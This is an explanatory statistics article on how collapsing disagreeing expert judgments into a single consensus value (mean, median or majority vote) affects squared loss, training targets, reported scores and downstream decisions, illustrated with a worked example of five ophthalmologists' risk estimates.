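# Training Models on Experts Who Disagree: What a Single Consensus Value Does to Squared Loss

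## Expert judgments, consensus values and squared loss

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that each pair a case (an image, a patient's record, a paragraph of text) with the answer the program should give. For many tasks, only people can supply the answers. For example, ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina, physicians decide whether a chatbot's medical advice is good enough, and linguists tag the words of a sentence. When several people judge the same case, they often disagree, and dataset builders usually reduce their answers to one number or label before training.

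Such disagreement is common even among specialists. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases in a dataset for testing medical AI. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The median case had only two graders, and a larger panel would have split more often because a third grader may disagree with two who agree. The paper also cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline atypia, a class of abnormal but not clearly cancerous tissue.

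### One case, five experts

Suppose five ophthalmologists each estimate the probability that a patient's eye disease will need treatment within a year. They answer 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Most of the arithmetic below uses this invented example.

Here, a *model* is a function f that takes a case x and returns a prediction f(x). Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its predictions are as close as possible, on average, to the *training targets*, which are the answers in the worked examples. The *loss* is a formula that defines closeness by turning a prediction and a target into a penalty. *Squared loss* is the square of the difference between the two, so if the model predicts 0.4 and the target is 0.6, the penalty is 0.04.

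The *expert pool* is the population of experts whose judgments the model should predict or draw on. It might be every retina specialist in a country, in which case the few who graded a given image are a sample from it. Here, to keep the sums short, the five are the whole pool. The *pool mean*, m(x), is the average judgment the whole pool would give on case x, which is 0.4. The *pool variance*, v(x), is the variance of one judgment of the case by a randomly drawn expert. To get it, take each expert's distance from 0.4, square it, and average the squares:

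(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36) / 5 = 0.124

More than half of that comes from the one expert who answered 1.0.

The *consensus value*, c(x), is the single number that replaces the experts' judgments of case x. Depending on who builds the dataset, it could be the mean (0.4), the median (0.2) or another number. A prediction's *full loss* is its squared error averaged over the individual experts' judgments, and its *collapsed loss* is its squared error against the consensus value. A model that predicts 0.4 has a full loss of 0.124 whichever consensus value the dataset builder chooses, but its collapsed loss is zero if that value is the mean and 0.04 if it is the median.

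### How five answers become one

When experts give numbers, the obvious summaries are the mean (0.4 here) and the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted (0.2 here). The two can differ a lot in practice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean answer was 16.2% and the median 5%, a difference of more than a factor of three. As with the five ophthalmologists, some respondents gave answers far above the rest, which raised the mean but not the median.

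When experts choose among classes, the usual summary is a majority vote. If the five ophthalmologists had to say whether treatment is more likely than not, three would say no and two would say yes, so the label in the dataset would be "no".

Experts can also reach a consensus without a formula, by letting a senior expert decide or by talking until they agree. Eye imaging uses all of these methods. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the published evidence for 36 AI products that regulators had approved for reading eye images. Of the 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy, 29 had one grader per image, 43 had two and 41 had three or more; the studies did not specify the number for the rest. Graders resolved disagreements by discussion, majority vote, passing the image round again until everyone agreed, or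 calling in a senior clinician.

Single studies show how much the recipe varies for what is nominally the same task, grading diabetic damage to the retina:

- In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, the reference answer was the grade of one consultant with over fifteen years of experience.
- In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded independently and a senior retina specialist decided the cases on which they differed.
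- In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three consultants graded 1,001 eyes, the majority grade stood, and the researchers discarded any eye that got three different grades.

Discarding three-way splits removes the most contested eyes from the test, so the accuracy figure applies only to eyes on which at least two specialists agreed.

Seniority and discussion can also put the consensus value almost anywhere. If the senior ophthalmologist in the running case is the one who said 1.0, then c(x) is 1.0. It need not even match an answer that any of the judges gave. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey of work on language and images, show a photograph whose official label is "street" although every annotator who later judged it chose "inside city". (Researchers in these fields call the people who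 supply labels annotators. Many are paid crowd workers with no special expertise, but the arithmetic is the same for them.)

### Which summary minimises which loss

Suppose a model must give one number for the case and is scored by its average error over the five experts. *Absolute error* is the size of the gap between the model's number and an expert's. *0–1 error* is 0 for an exact match and 1 otherwise. The three natural candidates score as follows.

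| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | 0–1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (mean) | **0.124** | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 (median) | 0.164 | **0.28** | 0.8 |
| 0.1 (most common answer) | 0.214 | 0.30 | **0.6** |

Each candidate is best in one column, and this would hold for other numbers too. The average squared error of a prediction p has slope 2(p − m(x)), which is negative below the mean m(x) and positive above it, so the error is lowest at the mean.

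Under absolute error, raising the prediction from 0.2 by 0.01 moves it 0.01 closer to the two experts above and 0.01 further from the three at or below, so the total error rises. Lowering it also raises the total, because it moves further from more experts than it moves closer to. Only the number of experts on each side matters, not their distance. If the expert who said 1.0 had said 0.7 instead, the mean would fall to 0.34 but the median would stay at 0.2.

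0–1 error counts misses, so the best prediction is the answer that most experts gave. This works well for classes but less well for numbers on a continuous scale, where exact matches are mostly an accident of rounding. The usual fix is to accept any prediction within some tolerance. As *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) states more formally, the best prediction is then the midpoint of the interval, twice as wide as the tolerance, that contains the most probability. With a tolerance of 0.05, the best prediction for the five ophthalmologists is 0.15. None of them gave that number, but it is within 0.05 of both 0.1s and the 0.2.

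The mean is the best prediction under a family of losses called Bregman functions, which includes squared loss. For yes-or-no outcomes, the family also includes logarithmic loss, the standard choice for training classifiers. For counts, however, 0–1 error is essentially the only loss under which the most common answer is the best prediction, according to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021).

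The best prediction therefore depends on the scoring formula. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that anyone who collects or grades single-number predictions should either announce the formula in advance, so that forecasters can choose the number that suits it, or ask for a specific summary, such as the mean, and score it with a formula which that summary minimises. Asking only for "a prediction" and then applying any convenient error measure breaks this rule.

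A simulation in the same paper illustrates the problem. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One knows the process that generates the prices and always forecasts the true mean. An "optimist" always says 5, and a "pessimist" always says 0.05. Under squared error the informed forecaster wins easily, with 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beats the informed forecaster, 0.96 to 0.97. Under relative error, which divides the gap by the forecast, the optimist wins. The informed forecaster lost on those two scores because the mean was the wrong summary to report for them. Gneiting also added a fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge but tailored the forecast to each score. That forecaster beat the optimist and the pessimist on every score.

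Under this rule, training with absolute error on a dataset of median expert judgments is appropriate if the aim is to predict the median expert's judgment. Scoring those medians as though they were means does not correspond to any particular aim.

### Predicting experts and predicting facts

A model trained on the five ophthalmologists' judgments could predict either what experts would say about the patient or whether the patient will need treatment, which is what the experts are estimating. Both tasks can use the same training data, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

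The best prediction of the experts' judgments can differ from the best prediction of the patient's outcome. Suppose that among a hundred patients whom the model cannot tell apart from this one, fifteen go on to need treatment. If we code the outcome as 1 for treatment and 0 for none, the mean is 0.15. Under squared loss, 0.15 is therefore the best prediction of the outcome, with an average error of 0.1275, compared with 0.19 for a prediction of 0.4. But 0.4 is the better prediction of the experts' judgments, with a full loss of 0.124, compared with 0.1865 for 0.15. A hospital that wants to know how its specialists would triage the patient should prefer 0.4, and one that wants to book the right number of treatment slots should prefer 0.15.

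In most evaluations of eye-imaging AI, "accuracy" is the rate of agreement with human graders. Ong and colleagues found that the reference answer typically came from people grading the same image the product analyzed. Only a small subset of datasets used findings from elsewhere, such as an examination through dilated pupils or a more thorough set of photographs. Agreement with graders may track disease very well, but comparing the product with graders alone cannot show whether it does.

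In some tasks, such as the survey of AI researchers, a fact exists but nobody can check it yet. A model that reproduces the survey answers is therefore a model of AI researchers, though it may also be useful for forecasting. In other tasks, it is doubtful that there is a fact at all. Uma and colleagues contrast tiny, blurred photographs, where annotators disagree but the object is still either a cat or a deer, with tweets labelled as sexist or not, where annotators disagree because they have different views of what sexism is. It makes sense to ask who was right about a photograph, but Uma and colleagues argue that any single label for the tweets would be arbitrary.

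### Labels, scoring rules and calibration

A *hard label* is a training target that names one class only. A *soft label* gives the share of experts who chose each class. On the question whether treatment is more likely than not, the hard label by majority vote is "no" and the soft label is 60% no, 40% yes. (That 40% equals the pool mean by coincidence. Ask instead whether the probability is above 0.7 and the share of yes votes drops to 20%, while the mean stays at 0.4.)

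A *proper scoring rule* is a score for probabilistic predictions whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. It is *strictly* proper if no other report does equally well. Similarly, expected squared loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true mean. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives as its first example the Brier score, which is squared error applied to a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. If an event has a true chance of 0.4, reporting 0.4 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while reporting 0.2 raises it to 0.28.

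*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so an event should happen in 40% of the cases to which a model gives a probability of 0.4. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that a forecaster who states the event's overall frequency for every case is perfectly calibrated, even though these forecasts give no information about any particular case. Claims about calibration also need to specify whether the frequencies are those of experts' votes or of events.

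### Three views of the disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) sorts more than 110 works on disagreeing annotators partly by what each model predicts: a consensus label, the answers of single annotators, the answers of groups, or the full distribution of answers. These targets reflect three interpretations of disagreement. It may be error around one answer, which the model should recover. It may be a distribution, which the model should predict. Or it may come from distinct views, which the model should learn separately for each person or group. Researchers can try all three approaches on the same data, as *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) does for sexism detection in Arabic comments by comparing training on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's own labels.

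## What collapsing the judgments does to the loss, and when it matters

Squared loss treats disagreement the same way whether it comes from mistakes or from real differences of view. The full loss is the sum of a part that depends on the model's prediction and a part that depends only on the experts' judgments. Collapsing the judgments to their mean removes only the second part, while collapsing them to any other number also changes the first, which is the part that training acts on.

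### Splitting the full loss

Take one case, write y for one expert's judgment, and shorten f(x), m(x), v(x) and c(x) to f, m, v and c. Adding and subtracting m inside the square gives

(f − y)² = ((f − m) + (m − y))²

= (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average over the experts. The term (f − m)² is the same for every expert, so averaging leaves it alone. The middle term vanishes, because m is the average of the judgments and so the differences m − y average to zero. The average of (m − y)² is v by definition. Therefore

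**full loss = (f − m)² + v**

For the five ophthalmologists (m = 0.4, v = 0.124), the formula gives a loss of 0 + 0.124 = 0.124 for a prediction of 0.4 and 0.04 + 0.124 = 0.164 for a prediction of 0.2. No single prediction can have a loss below 0.124, because one number cannot equal several different answers.

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proves the same identity for any set of numbers with any fixed weights, as long as the mean and variance use those weights. For example, if the ophthalmologist who answered 1.0 counts double, the mean, and so the best prediction, rises to 0.5, and the variance rises to 0.153.

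Over a dataset, the full loss is the average of (f(x) − m(x))² plus the average of v(x). Yang calls the average variance the irreducible error because better training cannot lower it.

### What a different consensus value changes

The collapsed loss is (f − c)². Subtracting it from the full loss and factoring the difference of two squares gives the gap:

full loss − collapsed loss = v + (f − m)² − (f − c)²

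= **v + (m − c)(m + c − 2f)**

If c is the mean, the second term is zero and the gap is v for every prediction. For any other c, the gap depends on f, so the collapse favours some predictions over others. The table shows three predictions for the running case under three consensus values: the mean, the median, and a senior expert's answer of 1.0.

| Prediction | Full loss | Collapsed, c = 0.4 (mean) | Collapsed, c = 0.2 (median) | Collapsed, c = 1.0 (senior expert) |
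|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **0.124** | **0** | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.164 | 0.04 | **0** | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.484 | 0.36 | 0.64 | **0** |

The prediction 0.4 has a lower full loss than 0.2 but a higher loss against the median. Collapsing can also make a model look worse than it is. In the senior expert's column, the prediction 0.4 has a collapsed loss of 0.36, almost three times its full loss.

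The same thing happens during training. Most training methods repeatedly compute the slope (gradient) of the loss and move the prediction downhill. The full loss has slope 2(f − m) and the collapsed loss has slope 2(f − c). The full slope minus the collapsed slope is 2(c − m), which does not depend on f, so collapsing changes the slope by the same amount at every prediction. If training on the median starts from 0.4, the full loss is flat there but the collapsed loss has slope 0.4, so the prediction moves down toward 0.2, and longer training only brings it closer.

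"Bias" can therefore refer to the value of the loss or to the best prediction. Collapsing the judgments to their mean biases the value of the loss by exactly v but leaves the best prediction unbiased. Collapsing them to their median usually biases both.

The bias in the predictions can still cancel over a dataset. A model fits the average consensus value over all the cases it cannot tell apart, so if c is above m in some of these cases and below it in others, the errors partly offset each other. This is unlikely for judgments of small probabilities. Nobody can answer below zero, so the outliers are mostly high, and the median is consistently below the mean.

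### Panels of a few experts

Real datasets rarely contain the whole pool. Suppose now that the pool is large but has the same spread of opinion as the five ophthalmologists, so that 40% of its members would answer 0.1 and a fifth each would answer 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Then m is still 0.4 and v is still 0.124. A dataset builder draws K experts at random and records their average. That average has mean m and variance v/K, so the derivation above gives

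**expected collapsed loss = (f − m)² + v/K**

With one expert per case, a model that predicts the pool mean perfectly has an expected loss of 0.124. The loss falls to 0.062 with two experts, 0.025 with five and 0.012 with ten. Because v/K does not depend on f, small panels do not shift the best prediction, but they make the targets noisier, so training needs more cases to reach it.

Panel medians are worse targets because the model's prediction then depends on the panel size and matches neither the pool's mean nor its median. A model trained with squared loss on the medians of many three-expert panels learns their average, which is 0.347 here. With five experts per panel, the average falls to 0.318, and as panels grow it approaches the pool's median, 0.2.

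Subtracting s²/K from the collapsed loss estimates the model's squared distance from the pool mean. Here s² is the panel's sample variance, the sum of squared distances from the panel's average divided by K − 1. On average s² equals v, so the corrected loss equals (f − m)² on average. The correction only makes sense for averages over many cases, because a single corrected value can be negative, which is impossible for a squared distance. If two experts answer 0.1 and 0.6, their average is 0.35 and s² is 0.125. A prediction of 0.4 then has a collapsed loss of 0.0025 and a corrected loss of 0.0025 − 0.0625 = −0.06.

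In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020), Loukina, Madnani and colleagues derive this correction for software that grades essays and spoken answers. When each response has two human ratings, their estimate of the variance is half the average squared difference between them. They also cover datasets in which only some responses have a second rating. These responses must be a random sample, and they recommend at least 1,000 of them, or perhaps 500 if the two raters' scores correlate above 0.65. Their employer, the Educational Testing Service, publishes the code. The variance function, written by Loukina and Madnani (*Source code for rsmtool.utils.prmse*), issues a warning and returns nothing if no response has two human scores.

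The correction assumes that raters' errors average to zero, have a finite variance and do not depend on the response. It also assumes that raters are drawn at random from the pool. If strict raters get different cases from lenient ones, the panel averages are biased, and subtracting a variance does not remove that bias.

Finally, the errors must be independent of one another. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, show what happens otherwise. If V is the variance of one person's answer and γ is the correlation between two people's errors, then the average of k answers has variance

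γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Adding people shrinks only the term divided by k. Amin and colleagues asked people to guess what share of a group would find an online comment toxic. Averaging more people's guesses improved accuracy quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off, as the formula predicts.

Suppose the errors of experts who trained at the same clinic have a correlation of 0.3. With V = 0.124 and five experts, the variance of their average is 0.055, more than twice the 0.025 that v/K gives. Subtracting s²/K removes only 0.017 of this, because correlated errors also make the experts' judgments more alike, which lowers s². The remaining 0.037 looks like model error.

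### When averaging is harmless

Collapsing the judgments to their mean leaves the fitted model unchanged if each case keeps its weight and the loss is plain squared loss. If the user also needs only a point prediction, meaning one best number per case, nothing is lost. The full and collapsed losses differ by a constant, so they have the same slope at every setting of the model's parameters. This holds for any model, from a straight line to a large neural network, and for any panel, however small.

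The condition on weights is easy to break by accident. Suppose one patient has five judgments that average 0.4, and another has a single judgment of 0.9. If the training file has one row per judgment, the first patient counts five times as much as the second, and a model that must give both the same prediction will predict 0.483. If the file has one row per patient, it will predict 0.65. Multiplying each patient's collapsed loss by the number of judgments brings the prediction back to 0.483. Neither prediction is wrong in itself, but a researcher who switches file formats may not notice that the weights have changed.

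Averaging even has a small advantage over training on one judgment at a time. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses a method that picks one random annotator per case, and notes that this gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over all the annotators. But the estimate is noisy. For a model that already predicts 0.4, the five ophthalmologists' answers give slopes of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.2. These average to zero because 0.4 is the best prediction. Training on any one answer still pushes the model away from 0.4, while training on the mean gives a slope of zero every time and leaves the prediction where it is.

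*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) derives the equivalent result for classifiers with logarithmic loss. Training on one sampled vote at a time and training on the full vote shares have the same expected objective. Sampling only adds variance to the gradient, and the added variance grows with the annotators' disagreement.

### Reporting the size of the loss

Most papers report the loss, or a score that depends on it, as well as using it for training. The missing v matters in a reported loss even when collapsing the judgments doesn't change the model. In the running case, a model that predicts 0.4 has a collapsed loss of zero against the pool mean, but its typical distance from a specialist is √0.124, or about 0.35. A hospital that saw only the zero loss might expect the model to match the next specialist it asks.

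The choice also affects claims about relative improvement. Suppose an old model's squared distance from the pool mean is 0.02 and a new model's is 0.01. The new model halves the error measured against the mean. It lowers the full loss, which measures distance to individual experts, by 7%, from 0.144 to 0.134. Both figures are correct, and the new model is better by 0.01 on either measure.

Small panels distort scores in the opposite direction, making good models look bad. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and compared those scores with the rounded average of two noisy raters. Uto measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a common index on which 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.961 when the raters' errors had a standard deviation of 1 point and 0.797 when it was 3 points. A model that predicted every true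 score exactly would get the same kappas, and a reader who did not know how noisy the raters were might conclude that it needed more work.

Loukina and colleagues simulated how far this can distort a comparison between datasets. They generated 10,000 responses with known true scores and 200 raters of varying reliability, then tested one fixed set of machine scores against different pairs of raters. The machine scores explained 80% of the variance in the true scores, but between 43% and 71% of the variance in the average of two raters, depending only on how reliable the raters were. After the correction for rater variance, the range was 76% to 82%. With only 100 double-scored responses and unreliable raters, however, some corrected figures were around 160%, which is impossible and means the sample was too small.

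A dataset that contains only consensus values does not allow this correction. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the underlying problem for predictions of yes-or-no outcomes. A large squared loss may mean that the outcome is inherently random or that it follows a pattern too complex for the model, and the loss alone does not show which. For expert judgments, a better model could reduce the loss only in the second case.

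### Curved transformations

Suppose three experts estimate how many people in a town will catch a new virus, and they answer 10, 100 and 1,000. The mean is 370. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the answers are 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2, which converts back to 100.

An analyst who stores only the mean and later takes its logarithm gets 2.57 instead of 2. Training a model on logarithms and converting its predictions back gives 100, less than a third of the mean. Training on logarithms is common for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so this mistake is easy to make.

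The order of averaging and transforming does not matter if the transformation is a straight line. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* states the general property for scoring formulas: under squared error, the best prediction changes to match when the unit or zero point changes. The order does matter for any curve, and the difference between the two results grows with the disagreement. For example, if the cost of an outbreak rises with the square of its size, the average of the three squared estimates is 336,700, while the square of the average is 136,900. The difference, 199,800, equals v.

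Changing the loss can have the same effect. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows that if the squared error has a weight that depends on the outcome, the best prediction is a reweighted mean instead of the ordinary mean. Squared percentage error, which divides each error by the true value before squaring it, is a loss of this kind. It gives more weight to small answers, so for 10, 100 and 1,000 the best prediction is about 11. If the analyst first replaces the three answers with their mean, 370, and then trains with squared percentage error, the model learns to predict 370, so averaging first is harmless only with plain squared loss.

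Expert estimates can plausibly be as scattered as these three. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* examines expert judgments from several fields over several decades and finds that single-number forecasts are often fat-tailed, with extreme answers much more common than under a bell curve. Combining such forecasts tends to work badly whatever the weights, and adding experts makes it worse. In extreme cases the variance is infinite, so the v/K formula does not apply.

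### Decision thresholds

Often a prediction matters only because someone compares it with a cut-off. Suppose a clinic refers patients for treatment if their risk is above 0.3. It would refer the patient based on the mean of the five answers, 0.4, but not based on the median, 0.2. If the experts applied the cut-off themselves and then voted, the result would be three to two against referral. A dataset builder's choice to store the mean, the median or the majority vote may seem clerical, but it determines whether this patient is referred.

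For some decisions, the mean is the right value to store. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting wet without it incurs a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so carrying it is better when p is above 0.1.

Both expected losses are linear in p, so averaging them over several forecasters gives the same result as computing them from the forecasters' mean. Suppose four forecasters say there is no chance of rain and the fifth says 0.6. The mean is 0.12, which gives an expected loss of 0.088 for carrying the umbrella and 0.108 for leaving it. Carrying it is therefore the better choice, even though four of the five forecasters would leave it at home. Using the median, which is zero, would lead to the wrong choice. This assumes that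 the forecasters' mean is a good estimate of the actual chance of rain.

The mean is not enough when a rule depends on the share of experts who hold a view. Suppose the clinic seeks a second opinion whenever at least 30% of specialists would put the risk above 0.5. The rule applies to the patient in the running example, for whom the share is 40%, but not to a patient whom all five specialists rate at 0.4, for whom the share is zero. Both patients have a mean of 0.4, so the clinic cannot tell them apart using a model that predicts only the mean.

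### Judgments as model inputs

Experts' judgments can also be a model's inputs, instead of the answers it learns to predict. For example, a hospital might use specialists' average risk estimate to predict what a patient's care will cost. Noise in the judgments then has a different effect, making the model underestimate how strongly the cost depends on the risk.

Suppose that the cost z rises by β for each unit of the pool mean m, plus some unrelated variation. The model sees only the panel average, w = m + e, where the error e has variance v/K and is unrelated to m. A least-squares line has slope Cov(z, w)/Var(w). The covariance is β Var(m), since e has nothing to do with the cost, but the variance of w includes the error. So

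**fitted slope = β × Var(m) / (Var(m) + v/K)**

Here Var(m) is the variance of the pool mean across patients, and v is the average pool variance. This example assumes v = 0.124, Var(m) = 0.062 and a true slope of $10,000 per unit of risk.

| Experts per patient | Shrinkage factor | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | $3,300 |
| 2 | 0.50 | $5,000 |
| 5 | 0.71 | $7,100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | $8,300 |

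Collecting data on more patients does not reduce the shrinkage, which depends only on the number of experts per patient. Noise in a *target* does not cause shrinkage. If the hospital predicted the experts' judgments from the cost instead, the noise would only scatter the points around the same line.

*Generalized measurement error* compares several ways of measuring the input to one regression. The true input had a variance of 9, and the slope was 4.98 without measurement error. With an error variance of 4, the formula gives a factor of 9/13, or 0.69, and the slope fell to 3.21. With an error variance of 2, the factor is 0.82, and the slope was 4.11.

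In classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement error in exams, this factor is the *reliability* of an average score. Uto uses it to show that even a perfect model's correlation with the panel averages cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. With two experts per patient in the table above, the limit is √0.50, or 0.71.

The shrunken slope of $3,300 is right for prediction if the hospital will always have one specialist per patient, because a high estimate from one specialist is partly chance. It is wrong as a measure of the true effect of risk on cost, and it is wrong for prediction if the panel size changes. If the hospital moves from one specialist to five without refitting the model, it will budget an extra $1,000 for a patient whose panel average is 0.3 above the norm, when the best estimate is about $2,100. Correcting the slope requires v, which a table of panel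 averages does not contain.

### Dropping contested cases

Researchers sometimes discard the cases on which experts disagree, or give them less weight, because they consider the labels unreliable. Lower weights are reasonable if the model has the right form, since noisy targets provide less information about where the curve lies and giving them less weight makes the fit more precise. But if the model is too simple to match the pool mean everywhere, the weights determine where it fits the mean poorly.

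For example, sort patients into three equal groups by visible damage to the retina, scored 0, 1 and 2. The pool means are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The experts agree about the first two groups but disagree about the most damaged eyes as widely as they did in the running case. Fit a straight line to the three means:

| Training data | Prediction at score 0 | At score 1 | At score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
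| All cases, equal weight | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Contested cases at half weight | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Contested cases dropped | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A line fitted without the contested cases fits the remaining ones perfectly but gives the most damaged eyes the same risk as healthy ones. If the test set also leaves out contested cases, it does not reveal this error. A model flexible enough to fit all three means would predict 0.40 for the last group at any weight above zero, but at a weight of zero it would have no data for that group.

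A more flexible model does not help if the filter depends on the panel's own answers. Suppose that 80% of the pool would answer yes to a question, and the researcher asks three random experts and keeps only the unanimous cases. All three say yes with probability 0.512 and all three say no with probability 0.008, so the share of yes among the cases kept is 0.512/0.520, or 98%. A model trained on those cases will learn 98% instead of 80%. Like squared percentage error, this filter gives cases weights that depend on the outcome.

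### Learning the variance itself

Several of these problems would go away if the model predicted v(x) alongside m(x). Squared loss on single judgments gives the mean, but a short proof shows that no loss on single judgments gives the variance.

There is no loss L(r, y) for which the report r with the lowest average loss is always the pool's variance. Suppose there were. In a pool where everyone answers 0, the variance is 0, so r = 0 must minimise L(r, 0). In a pool where everyone answers 1, the variance is also 0, so r = 0 must minimise L(r, 1) too. If the two pools are mixed half and half, the average loss is ½L(r, 0) + ½L(r, 1), which r = 0 minimises because it minimises both terms. But the variance of the mixed pool is 0.25, which contradicts the assumption.

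*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* gives the general rule that if a summary is the best report under some loss on single outcomes, and two distributions have the same value of that summary, then every mixture of the two must have that value too. The mean meets this condition, but the variance does not.

One way around the obstacle is to learn the averages of both y and y². Squared loss can learn both because they are means, and the variance is the average of y² minus the square of the average of y. For the ophthalmologists, this is 0.284 − 0.16 = 0.124. The drawback is that errors in either learned average carry over into the variance estimate.

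Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, propose using two judgments at a time instead. If two experts judge a case independently, half the squared difference between their answers equals v on average. The answers 0.1 and 0.1 give 0, the answers 0.1 and 0.6 give 0.125, and the answers 0.1 and 1.0 give 0.405. Averaged over all pairs from the large pool, the result is 0.124. A model that trains on these values with squared loss, that is, with

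(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

therefore learns the variance directly. The proof of impossibility does not apply, because a mixed pool produces pairs such as 0 and 1 that neither of the original pools could produce.

Pairs of judgments on the same case also help separate the experts' disagreement from *model uncertainty*, which comes from the model's limited information about where the pool's judgments lie. Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance that an expert will say yes to each of a set of cases. It might be that 40% of experts would say yes to each case, or that all the experts would say yes to the same 40% of cases and the model can't distinguish those cases from the rest. Both situations produce the same data if each case has only one judgment. When two experts judge each case, both say yes 16% of the time in the first situation and 40% of the time in the second.

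*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) turns this into a training method in which the model predicts one expert's answer after seeing another's. If the model already predicts accurately how the experts' answers are split, seeing one answer doesn't help it predict another, so the size of the change in its prediction measures how much it has yet to learn about the split. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops a related method with formal guarantees. Its main stated limitation is that it needs several independent labels per case.

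If each case has only one judgment, a researcher can try pairing that judgment with one from a similar case. *Multi-Observation Regression* (Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated data with a single input feature and at most 200 samples. In one test, the mean followed a sine wave while the variance stayed at 1. Pairing neighbours estimated the variance well, but straight-line models of y and y² estimated it poorly because they could not fit the wave. Pairing also did better in a test where the models of y and y² were flexible enough to fit exactly.

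If the pool means of two neighbouring cases differ by 0.2, half the squared difference between their judgments overestimates the variance by 0.02 on average. The neighbours must therefore be close, and close neighbours are rare when there are many input features. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of half the number of features, even to estimate the average variance over the whole dataset. For 40 features, that is on the order of a million cases, and a retinal photograph has far more than 40 pixels. With real second judgments, the 1,000 double-scored responses that Loukina and colleagues recommend are usually enough to estimate that average, however many features there are.

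## The case for combining experts into one best estimate

Someone who wants to predict a fact, such as whether a patient's eye will need treatment, has little use for the pool variance. Disagreement among specialists does not change what will happen to the eye, so most of it is presumably error. The natural response is to combine their answers into the best available estimate and train on that. This view is most convincing when somebody can check the answer later. For example, radiologists may disagree about a lump on a mammogram, but a biopsy usually shows whether it is cancer.

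### Why the mean beats the typical expert

The identity for the full loss, (f − m)² + v, holds whatever number f is, so f can be the truth. Write t for the true value and put it in place of f. The full loss is then the experts' average squared error, and rearranging gives

**(m − t)² = average individual squared error − v**

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem in *Leveraging Diversity*. Suppose the true probability in the running case is 0.3. The five ophthalmologists' squared errors are 0.04, 0.04, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.49, which average 0.134. Subtracting the variance of their answers, 0.124, leaves 0.01, the squared error of the mean answer, 0.4. The expert who answered 0.2 did as well as the mean, but nobody could have known in advance which expert would.

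Page also applies the theorem to Francis Galton's record of fairgoers guessing the weight of an ox. The guesses had an average squared error of 2,956.0 and a variance of 2,955.4, so the squared error of the mean guess was 0.6. A typical guess was therefore off by about 54 pounds, while the mean guess was off by less than one pound.

The same thing happens when the experts are models. Netflix once offered $1 million to anyone whose predictions of film ratings beat its own by 10%. One team, BellKor, started with 107 models. Compared with Netflix's predictions, the best single model was 6.8% better and a combination of models was 8.4% better.

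### What the algebra leaves open

People sometimes cite the theorem to argue that anyone who disagrees with a group should move toward the group's average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues against this in *The Error of Crowds* (2007). The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any set of forecasts, even numbers unrelated to the quantity being forecast. It guarantees only that the mean has a lower squared error than the experts have on average. If the true value in the running case were 0.9, the mean would miss it by 0.5, and its squared error of 0.25 would still be lower than the experts' average of 0.374.

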